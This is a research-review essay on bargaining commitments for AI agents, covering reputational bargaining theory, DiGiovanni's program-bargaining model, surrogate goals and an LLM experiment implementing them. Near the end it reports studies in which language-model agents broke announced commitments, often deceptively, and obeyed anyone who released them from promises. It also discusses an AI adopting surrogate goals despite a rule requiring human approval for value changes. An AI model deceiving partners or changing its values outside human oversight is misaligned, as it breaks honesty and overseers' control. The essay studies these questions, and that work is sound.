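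Abreu and Gul find that as obstinate bargainers become very rare on both sides, delay disappears and two equally patient bargainers each get about half, provided that there are enough kinds of obstinate bargainer to imitate. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) allows for committed bargainers that change their demands over time or respond to what the other side does. Even then, a bargainer can secure almost the best share available by imitating one that makes the same demand in every period. This result assumes that committed bargainers truthfully announce how they will behave.

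Fanning and Wolitzky describe a variant by the economist Kambe that is closer to the deliberating AI's position. Both bargainers are free when they make their demands and may become bound by them only afterward. They make compatible demands and agree at once, and the side more likely to become bound gets more. A bargainer with a 1 in 10 chance of becoming bound gets two thirds of the resource if its equally patient rival has a 1 in 100 chance. But this result requires each side to know both chances precisely, and an AI partway through its deliberation may not know even its own.

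Imitation also undermines the worked example's assumption that the share of stubborn rivals is fixed. If the agent gives way more readily to rivals that seem unable to back down, more rivals will try to seem that way.

### What a small chance of commitment guarantees

Abreu and Gul's predictions require both sides to know how common each kind of obstinacy is and to expect the same pattern of play. Wolitzky (2011), in *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, asks what a bargainer can secure while assuming much less. She announces a path of demands. Her opponent is rational and thinks there is at least some probability ε that she is bound to follow it. He may believe anything at all about what she will do if she isn't bound. In the basic model, only she can make a commitment. The largest share she can guarantee herself is

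$$\frac{1}{1-\ln \varepsilon}$$

The share of the resource that a bargainer can guarantee herself falls slowly as she becomes less likely to be bound by a commitment. It is about 30% if the chance that she is bound is 1 in 10, 13% if it is 1 in 1,000 and 7% if it is 1 in a million.

A bargainer who starts with little credibility can make up for it by asking for less, because a modest demand builds her reputation faster. Her opponent will refuse a modest demand only if he expects her to improve her offer soon. If she doesn't, he quickly becomes more convinced that she can't back down, and he eventually accepts.

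She does best by announcing that she will demand the guaranteed share plus compensation for any delay. With ε at 1 in 10 and a discount rate of 10% a year, she starts by demanding 30% of the resource and raises her demand until it reaches the whole resource after about 12 years. If she never raised it, her opponent could make her worse off by accepting late.

Under this formula, a 2/7 chance of being bound guarantees her only 44%, and she needs about a 37% chance to guarantee half. The requirement is stricter than in the worked example because her opponent can delay and may hold mistaken beliefs about her, whereas the rival there makes one choice and knows q. A 1 in 10 chance guarantees about 30%, which is no more than the agent in the example would get by conceding. Wolitzky finds nearly the same guarantee when both sides may be bound, as long as the opponent's chance of being bound is small.

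Laboratory evidence supports parts of this theory. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, had subjects play Abreu and Gul's game with obstinate bargainers among the players, and the others imitated them. But people do not always fully use the advantage that commitment gives them. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of subjects divide €12. One subject proposed a division and the other could reject it, leaving the proposer with €2 and herself with nothing. In one treatment, the second subject could first commit irrevocably to a minimum share. A purely selfish player should have insisted on €10, but subjects typically committed to about half.

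When both could commit at the same time, they stayed even closer to an equal split. In the later rounds of both treatments, they wasted almost nothing, while subjects who couldn't commit kept losing money to rejected offers. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the results. An AI without those concerns might make much harsher commitments.

### Rivals that can read the rule

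In these models, a bargainer infers from behaviour how firm its opponent is. AI systems might instead be able to inspect one another's commitments directly. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes how such systems might bargain. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each choose a program that decides what to demand and what to do if they fail to agree. Each program can take the other as an input, so neither AI has to choose between making a rigid demand and giving in to whoever committed first. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would accept, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if refused.

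Before settling on a program, each AI can think further or develop better ways of committing itself. It can also bind itself to a partial commitment, such as never accepting less than half, or handing later decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory. Finally, it can open or close the channels through which it learns what the other has committed to.

When an AI can't yet make the commitment it wants, it can be useful to close the channel through which it would learn of the other bargainer's commitments. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will. Bob may commit to a high demand in the meantime, hoping that she will learn of it and adjust. If she closes the channel and he can see that she has, his demand can't influence her, so he has less reason to make it. The risk is that Bob may also close the channel through which he would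 learn of Alice's commitments.

DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. In the terms of the worked example, q is always 0 or 1 and the rival can see which. He also leaves out reputation and the choices human developers make when they train the systems. In Crawford's model, impasse arises because the bargainers are uncertain how much they would lose by backing down. The AIs in DiGiovanni's model have no such uncertainty, so it is not obvious why they should ever fight.

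### Programs that soften their demands

In the companion essay *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni argues that the AIs may fight because each attempt to avoid a clash can make the other side demand more. Bob could wait until Alice has registered her program on a server that both trust, read it, and then make compatible demands. But Alice's program may be able to tell whether he looked. Looking would suggest that he probably meant to adjust to her, so she has reason to demand more if he looked.

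Bob could instead commit without looking but choose a program that softens: it makes an initial demand, then lowers it if it is incompatible with Alice's. Alice then has reason to write a program that demands more from any program that softens. Bob can foresee this and may prefer a program that never softens, accepting some risk of conflict.

Suppose Bob initially demands 60 and thinks there is an 80% chance that Alice will leave him that much if he is firm. Otherwise, they will fight and he will get nothing. A firm program would get him 48 on average. A program that lowers its demand to 40 rather than fight would get him 56 on average if it had no effect on her demands. But if her program detects that his will soften and raises its demand to 60, he gets only 40. If he thinks the chance of this is g, softening gets him 56 − 16g on average, so he should soften only if g is below one half.

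Bob's choice therefore depends on what he believes about Alice, and softening isn't always a mistake. DiGiovanni insists on reasoning about expected consequences in this way. He thinks slogans such as "Bob doesn't want to be exploited" don't explain why Bob would choose one program over another.

He also does not expect the two to avoid a clash by reasoning alike. Each could treat its own choice as settling the other's if their decision procedures were similar enough, but two AIs that share a decision theory may still model the problem differently or notice different evidence.

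For similar reasons, DiGiovanni doubts that AIs will play a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best response to the other's actual strategy. An AI may do worse by learning its rival's strategy before committing, so it has a reason to stay uncertain. It could try to predict the rival's strategy from past encounters, but those may have involved much lower stakes, and both sides may have revised their beliefs since. Crawford's model and Abreu and Gul's both assume equilibrium, which is a reason to be cautious about their precise predictions. Wolitzky's guarantee doesn't rely on equilibrium, though it does require the opponent to put some minimum probability on the announced commitment.

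### A clause that permits revision after reflection

Suppose the deliberating AI adds a clause to its rule letting it revise the rule once it has finished reflecting on its values. A rival that reads the rule will see the clause. Does the clause invite harder demands, as softening does?

A clause that lets the AI reconsider its commitment can weaken that commitment if the rival's demand affects the reflection. Suppose the AI may reconsider whenever insisting would lead to war. A rival can then trigger the reconsideration by demanding 70 units, and the AI will compare the remaining 30 with nothing. If it uses Gauthier's revised test, under which carrying out a failed threat is never worthwhile, it will give way every time, so the clause turns the rule into a softening program. The result may be similar if rivals can choose which arguments the AI hears or make it aware of possibilities that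 would weaken its resolve.

A clause that only changes what the AI demands can avoid this problem. Suppose the AI negotiating over the star system commits to demanding half if it settles on the expansive view and a third if it settles on the modest view, and to fighting for that share in either case. The rival thinks the two views are equally likely and cannot influence which one the AI settles on. If the rival demands two thirds before the AI has finished deliberating, it gets two thirds half the time and a war half the time, which averages to one third of the system if war is worth nothing to it. If it waits and takes what the AI doesn't demand, it averages seven twelfths. The rival therefore does better by waiting, even though the AI's demand may later fall.

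The answer is less clear if reflection could lead the AI to abandon the rule, for example because it decides that fighting is wrong. The rival can't influence that conclusion, but it can estimate its probability and base its demand on that estimate. In the worked example without hard-coding, the rival demands 70 if the settled agent would keep its rule 20% of the time, but not if it would keep it half the time. Unlike a softening program, a clause that lets the AI abandon the rule on reflection doesn't make the rule more likely to give way when the rival demands more. The clause encourages a larger demand only if the rule was already too likely to fail, and a little hard-coding can correct that.

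It also matters whether the rival has to choose its demand before it learns the result of the reflection. These are the units that the agent in the worked example can expect, when the rival knows the chance that the rule will survive:

| Chance that the rule survives reflection | Rival chooses before the result | Rival sees the result first |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 | 34 |
| 50% | 50 | 40 |
| 80% | 50 | 46 |

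An agent whose rule will probably not survive does better to announce the result, because it avoids pointless wars and gives up little. Once the chance of survival reaches 2/7, the agent does better if the rival has to choose first. It could encourage this by demanding more from any rival that waits, as Alice does when Bob looks at the server. But a rival that expected to lose by waiting might commit blindly to 70, which would bring back the risk of war.

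An AI might be able to give way only to rivals that are not trying to take advantage of its clause. DiGiovanni describes renegotiation programs that change their behaviour only if the other side would have made the same demands against an otherwise identical program that never renegotiates. If Alice demands more because she sees that Bob will renegotiate, his program will not do so. The deliberating AI could similarly let its reflection soften the rule only towards rivals that would have demanded just as much without the clause.

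That would deal with rivals that raise their demands on reading the clause, but it wouldn't deter one that committed to demanding 70 from everybody, because that rival makes the same demand with or without the clause. If many agents lowered their demands when facing such rivals, more rivals would choose to make the same commitment. A renegotiation program can avoid this problem because it doesn't have to fall back on a lower demand, whereas an agent that gives up its claim to 50 has nothing else to offer.

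The AI therefore does best to keep its reflection independent of the dispute, and it has to convince its rival that it has done so. It could close its information channels until it finished reflecting, so that no demand could reach it. But after decades of isolation, it would have missed anything useful its rival could have told it, and it might find that the rival had used those years to commit to demanding 70.

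## A bargaining disposition built into language-model agents

An agent can make a failed bargain less damaging without changing how hard it bargains. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to build such a disposition into language models. In their example, Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. His competitor Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent gives in, Bob loses the market. If it refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she wastes $100 and damages his business.

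Bob can prepare for this by making his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn $100 instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing. Preventing the burning is a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that draws threats away from what the agent's principal (the person it acts for) cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post a year later.

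### Why the two responses must match

Suppose the market is worth $300 to each of them, the advertisements would cost Bob $500 in lost business, and his agent gives in to such threats 40% of the time. Alice then gains an average of 0.4 × 300 − 0.6 × 100 = $60 from a threat, whether she threatens to buy advertisements or to burn money. Bob loses an average of $420 if she threatens to buy advertisements, but only $120 if she threatens to burn money.

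If the agent gave in to money-burning threats only 30% of the time, they would be worth $20 to Alice, and she would go back to advertisement threats. Giving in too often is also a mistake. If an agent gives in to advertisement threats only 20% of the time, Alice would lose $20 on average by making them. But if the same agent gave in to money-burning threats 60% of the time, she would gain $140 by making one, and Bob would lose $180 to a threat she would not otherwise have made.

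Even an exact match gives Alice no reason to prefer burning money, and she may doubt that the agent really minds the burning. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that it will ignore burnt money, she expects it to give in 36% of the time, and a threat to burn $100 is worth only $44 to her. DiGiovanni suggests compensating the threatener for this risk by letting a cheaper surrogate threat get the same response. Given her doubts, Alice would prefer to burn money if threatening to burn any amount under $75 worked as well as threatening to spend $100 on advertisements.

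Bob could instead make his agent less willing to give in to threats against his business. But a rival who overlooked the surrogate goal would then face a more stubborn agent than Bob would otherwise have wanted. Oesterheld and colleagues tested the version in which the agent responds equally to threats against the business and threats against the surrogate goal, partly because they expected that version to be harder to build.

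### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. In the example, Bob's average loss falls by $300 and Alice does at least as well as before. Bob would also gain if his agent gave in 30% or 90% of the time, so neither side has to work out how often it should give in. They also don't need to agree on what is fair, which Kokotajlo's two AIs failed to do.

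Another safe Pareto improvement is a simulated war. Two AIs make the same demands they would have made anyway, but if the demands clash, they simulate the war instead of fighting it and honour the result. In the star system, the winner would take matter and energy that a real war would have destroyed. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent, though he notes important differences. The renegotiation programs that rivals can read work on the same principle.

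The two sides may still disagree about which improvement to adopt. For example, each might insist on a simulation that overstates its own strength, which would replace the old bargaining problem with a new one.

### Four ways to build in the disposition

Oesterheld and colleagues compared four methods:

1. **A prompt.** They added instructions to the text that the model reads before deciding. The instructions explained surrogate goals, gave examples, and told the model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 exactly like one spending $1,000 to harm the user.
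2. **Fine-tuning.** They trained the model further, which changes its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. In the simplest version, they collected the model's answers to ordinary threats and trained it to give the same answers to the matching money-burning threats.
3. **Three-step scaffolding.** An outside program, called a scaffold, first asks the model whether a text contains a money-burning threat. If it does, the program asks the model to rewrite the threat as an ordinary one. It then asks the model to respond to the rewritten text.
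4. **Scaffolding with a trained translator.** This works in the same way, but uses a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The scaffold makes each request in a separate context that leaves out the model's earlier answers. Oesterheld and colleagues worried that the model would be less likely to give in if its context showed that the threat was harmless to its user. In the last step, the context contains only what looks like an ordinary threat, so if the first two steps work perfectly, the model must respond as it would to an ordinary threat.

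The experimenters tested the methods on 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 drafted and people reviewed twice and often corrected. In one scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner named David to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens to spread damaging rumours about his restaurant if he refuses. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn an equivalent amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a pointless version, in which the threatener might promise to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The model had to give in or refuse, and they sampled its answer 20 times per scenario.

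In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made matching the two responses trivial. Others often gave in to pointless threats, sometimes as readily as to real ones. The experimenters therefore told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore ineffective ones. These instructions partly produced the behaviour the experimenters were trying to reproduce.

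The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all old by the time the paper appeared. The experimenters fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024. They used 69 scenarios for training and kept 32 for testing. When training it to translate, they used 71 for training and kept 30 for testing.

### How closely the responses matched

For each scenario S, let p₀ be the chance that the original model gives in to the ordinary threat, and p₁ the chance that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. The experimenters measured the match by the average squared difference:

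$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[(p_1-p_0)^2\right]$$

A value of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points. With only 20 samples, chance can produce much larger values. Two models that each give in half the time would show an average squared difference of 0.025. The experimenters subtracted an estimate of this sampling error, so a close match can produce a result slightly below zero.

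Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the three-step scaffold was nearly as close, and the prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same across the models, but GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that its scaffold results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. GPT-3.5's own answers worked better than GPT-4's as training material for fine-tuning GPT-3.5.

Fine-tuning and the scaffold also barely changed responses to ordinary threats, while the prompt changed them considerably. This matters because Bob wants to redirect threats without changing how his agent bargains. Fine-tuned and scaffolded models generally did well at ignoring pointless threats, but the prompt's effect on responses to such threats varied by model.

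The experimenters also worried that an agent might start protecting banknotes everywhere, for instance by campaigning against art installations that burn them. They tested this with 1,216 scenarios that involved burning money but no threat. In 266 of them, someone planned to burn the money, and the rest involved accidents.

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|
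| Three-step scaffold | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | Slightly over 5% |
| Fine-tuning combined with the prompt | 9% |
| Prompt, without step-by-step reasoning | Over 10% |

Oesterheld and colleagues thought a change of more than 10% would be unacceptable in most uses. The scaffold does well by this standard because it passes a text on unchanged unless it detects a surrogate threat.

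On tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding, fine-tuning and the scaffold had little or no effect. The prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse, apparently because it refused more questions, but GPT-4's scores did not fall. The prompt also lowered a few models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. On a set of 197 statements about attitudes and personality, the scaffold did not change the models' answers. The prompt changed a few answers and made GPT-4 refuse to answer far more often.

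Overall, the experimenters favoured the three-step scaffold. Their tests, however, gave each surrogate threat an obvious ordinary counterpart and allowed only two responses. If David could answer the rumours with an advertising campaign, it would be unclear which response to burnt banknotes matched. The threats were also scripted, so the experiment shows how models respond to a threat to burn money, but not whether a real rival would choose to make one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that later work could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

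### An instruction, a change to the weights and outside code

The methods also differ in how firmly they fix the disposition. With prompting, the model reads the instruction again before each decision and has to work out what it requires. Whoever writes the prompt can delete the instruction, and a model that finds it unconvincing may not follow it. Prompting is the method closest to case-by-case choice, and it also produced the worst match.

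A fine-tuned model carries the disposition in its weights, so the model can't remove it just by deciding that the reasons for it were poor. In some versions, the training answers did not mention surrogate goals, and the model learned to respond to threats to burn money as though they were threats of real harm. Further training could still weaken the disposition. A rival would find it hard to confirm that a model has the disposition by inspecting its weights, but could test the model on sample threats.

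The scaffold is closer to a hard-coded rule, because outside code intercepts the threat before the model decides. The model can't refuse on the grounds that the threat is harmless, since it no longer has that information. A rival could inspect a short program more easily than a model's weights. But the program relies on the model to recognize and translate threats, and GPT-3.5's refusals show how this can fail. An agent that can edit its own code could also remove the scaffold unless someone else controls it.

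An agent with unsettled values has another reason to prefer the scaffold. Fine-tuning copies how often the model gave in to threats at the time of training. The scaffold queries the model each time, so if the model's response to ordinary threats later changes, its response to surrogate threats changes too. Suppose the AI gives in to 40% of ordinary threats while deliberating, and would give in to 10% after settling its values. With a scaffold, it would then also give in to 10% of surrogate threats. If fine-tuning had fixed the rate for surrogate threats at 40%, rivals could exploit the difference.

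### Whether a reflecting agent would keep the goal

Suppose Bob's agent later reflects on its goals, knowing that he gave it this one only to divert threats. If it really minds burnt money, it will judge any change to itself partly by how much money would burn. It then has a reason to keep the goal, just as a paperclip maximizer has a reason to keep wanting paperclips. But an agent that is still working out its values might decide that it has no good reason to value something Bob chose as a decoy.

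DiGiovanni points out that, instead of valuing unburnt money, the agent can adopt a policy of responding to surrogate threats as it would to equally credible threats against its real goal. Such an agent doesn't value the money itself, so it will keep the policy only if it thinks doing so serves Bob.

The case for keeping the policy is that rivals would otherwise threaten Bob's real interests again. Suppose ten rivals will threaten him in turn, each with the same stakes as Alice and aware of how the agent treated the previous one. If the agent keeps the policy, Bob loses $1,200 on average. If it drops the policy when the first rival threatens to burn money, he loses nothing that time, but the other nine rivals threaten advertisements and cost him $3,780 on average.

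Keeping the policy also passes Gauthier's revised test, even if Alice is the only rival. Giving in to her costs Bob $300, but if he had never installed the surrogate goal, she would have threatened the advertisements and cost him $420 on average. This holds only if Alice would have threatened Bob anyway. If she made a threat only because burning money was cheap, he would have been better off without the goal.

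The case for dropping the policy is strongest when no more threats will follow. If Alice is the last rival and has already threatened to burn her money, refusing costs Bob nothing, while keeping the policy costs him $120 on average. But if she can predict that the agent will refuse, she will threaten the advertisements instead. An agent that follows causal decision theory may refuse anyway, because refusing cannot change the threat she has already made. An updateless agent would keep the policy. Cooper and colleagues argue that reflection does not necessarily correct such differences in decision theory.

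If Bob gave his agent a general desire to prevent money from burning, the agent would waste resources on preventing accidents and art installations in which money burns, even after threats stopped altogether. It might also spend Bob's money on punishing Alice after she had burned hers. If Bob instead installed a policy limited to threats, the policy would use almost no resources once threats stopped, so the agent would have little reason to remove it.

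The experiment by Oesterheld and colleagues does not test whether an agent would keep a surrogate goal after reflecting on it. The experimenters did not ask the models to reconsider the goal, give them a way to remove it, or tell them that threats had ceased. With the scaffold, the question does not arise for the model that makes the final decision, because that model doesn't know that a surrogate goal is involved.

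### When to adopt a surrogate goal

DiGiovanni's research agenda gives a reason to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitment. Suppose Bob's agent knows it will later be given the goal of preventing rivals from burning their own money, but decides beforehand how often to give in to threats. It expects rivals to threaten to burn their money, which it doesn't yet care about, so it might as well commit to refusing every time. Alice can foresee this, so she has no reason to switch from threatening Bob's business to making threats that won't work. If the agent adopts the goal first, it minds burnt money as much as damage to Bob's business, and it has no reason to become more stubborn.

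DiGiovanni describes two conditions that a rival might impose before agreeing to a safe Pareto improvement. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands as it would if the rival had refused to take part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as it would if it had known that the rival would refuse. Because it expects its rival to take part, an agent might demand 60% of a resource whether or not the rival does. If it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the rival would refuse, it meets only the first condition.

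Researchers have not settled whether an agent must meet the second condition. If it must, the case for adopting the surrogate goal first is stronger, and even planning to adopt one later could cause trouble. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's example of someone who expects to use surrogate goals in an AI 20 years from now. It would be a problem if this expectation changed many of that person's decisions in the meantime.

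The deliberating AI would therefore have to adopt its surrogate goal when it knew least about its values. This is less risky than choosing a demand so early. To decide whether to hold out for half the star system, the AI must estimate how much half will be worth to it. To adopt a surrogate goal, it only needs to find something harmless for rivals to threaten, though it must still judge what will count as harmless once its values are settled.

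A rule against changing an AI's values could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, to guard against misalignment, the risk that it pursues goals they did not intend. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception that would let the AI adopt one if it could not consult humans, and he thinks this would add very little risk. The developers would still have to specify what counts as a surrogate goal, or the AI could use the exception to change its values in other ways. A policy of responding equally to both kinds of threat might not break the rule, since the AI could follow that policy without changing what it values.

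### Whether AI agents keep their commitments

Several recent experiments test whether AI agents do what they have said they will do. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models in six one-shot games. Each model was told what it and the other players had supposedly announced publicly, then chose privately what to do. In one game, diners split a bill evenly, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average. In games with only two options, they took more than 70% of the opportunities to gain by departing from them.

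GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning that the models wrote in 20,428 of these cases. Most models' reasoning usually did not acknowledge that they were breaking a promise. But the experimenters had chosen the announcements, so the models had no reasons of their own for making them.

In a companion study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made its own public announcement, and chose an action after seeing the others' announcements. The announcements were not binding.

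How often the models broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the game about the shared bill but only 15.3% in Weakest Link, where the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in Weakest Link and 61.9% in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless someone makes a sacrifice. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. Breaking an announcement could also help the group. In the game about the bill, Llama agents announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which left them all better off than if they had kept their word.

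In the games where agents broke their word most often, over 90% of the broken announcements already contradicted the agent's private plan, so these agents never meant to do what they announced. GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where it had planned to break only 4.5% of the announcements it broke. In 27.9% of all cases, it announced what it planned to do and then did something else after seeing the other announcements. This is the closest these experiments come to an agent reconsidering a commitment after learning something new. However, the private plan is also text that the model generates, and it may not reveal what determined the action.

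Some agents became more honest with experience and others less honest. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of the game about the bill, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements in the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma and 33–38% by the fifth. When the experimenters mixed models in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others did not, which made payoffs unequal in all ten rounds. An agent that judges a rival's credibility by how it would act itself could likewise misjudge whether the rival will keep its word.

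An agent may also let the wrong person release it from a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tests this in a scripted workplace chat. Smaller models kept promises even after the person they had promised released them. Larger models, and models that reasoned before answering, dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models resumed a promise when a bystander told them to. Telling the models who could release them from a promise corrected their excessive deference. A bargaining rule is not usually a promise to anyone, but it would be useless if the agent dropped it whenever a rival asked.

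In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents no choice about whether to keep a commitment. Their agents were simpler programs than language models and learned by trial and error. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The environment carries out the plan if all of them commit. Otherwise, they all act independently.

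In the prisoner's dilemma, this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Suppose each player proposes to cooperate and will commit only if the other has proposed the same. A player that proposes to defect, or refuses to commit, then ends up with mutual defection, which is worse for both. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the agents might never discover the better one. To help them find it, Zhu and colleagues penalized proposals during training unless every agent i could expect to do at least as well under the joint plan as by acting independently:

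$$\mathbb{E}_{m}\left[Q^i(s,m)\right]\ge \mathbb{E}_{a}\left[Q^i(s,a)\right]$$

Here s is the current situation, m is the set of proposed actions, a is the set of actions the agents would choose independently, and Qⁱ is agent i's expected long-run reward. Agents that learned this way earned more than agents using several other methods, including one that let them sign contracts to transfer rewards. They often did so by making commitments that benefited everyone. But the environment carries out each plan as soon as all the agents agree to it, so no agent has a chance to break its commitment.
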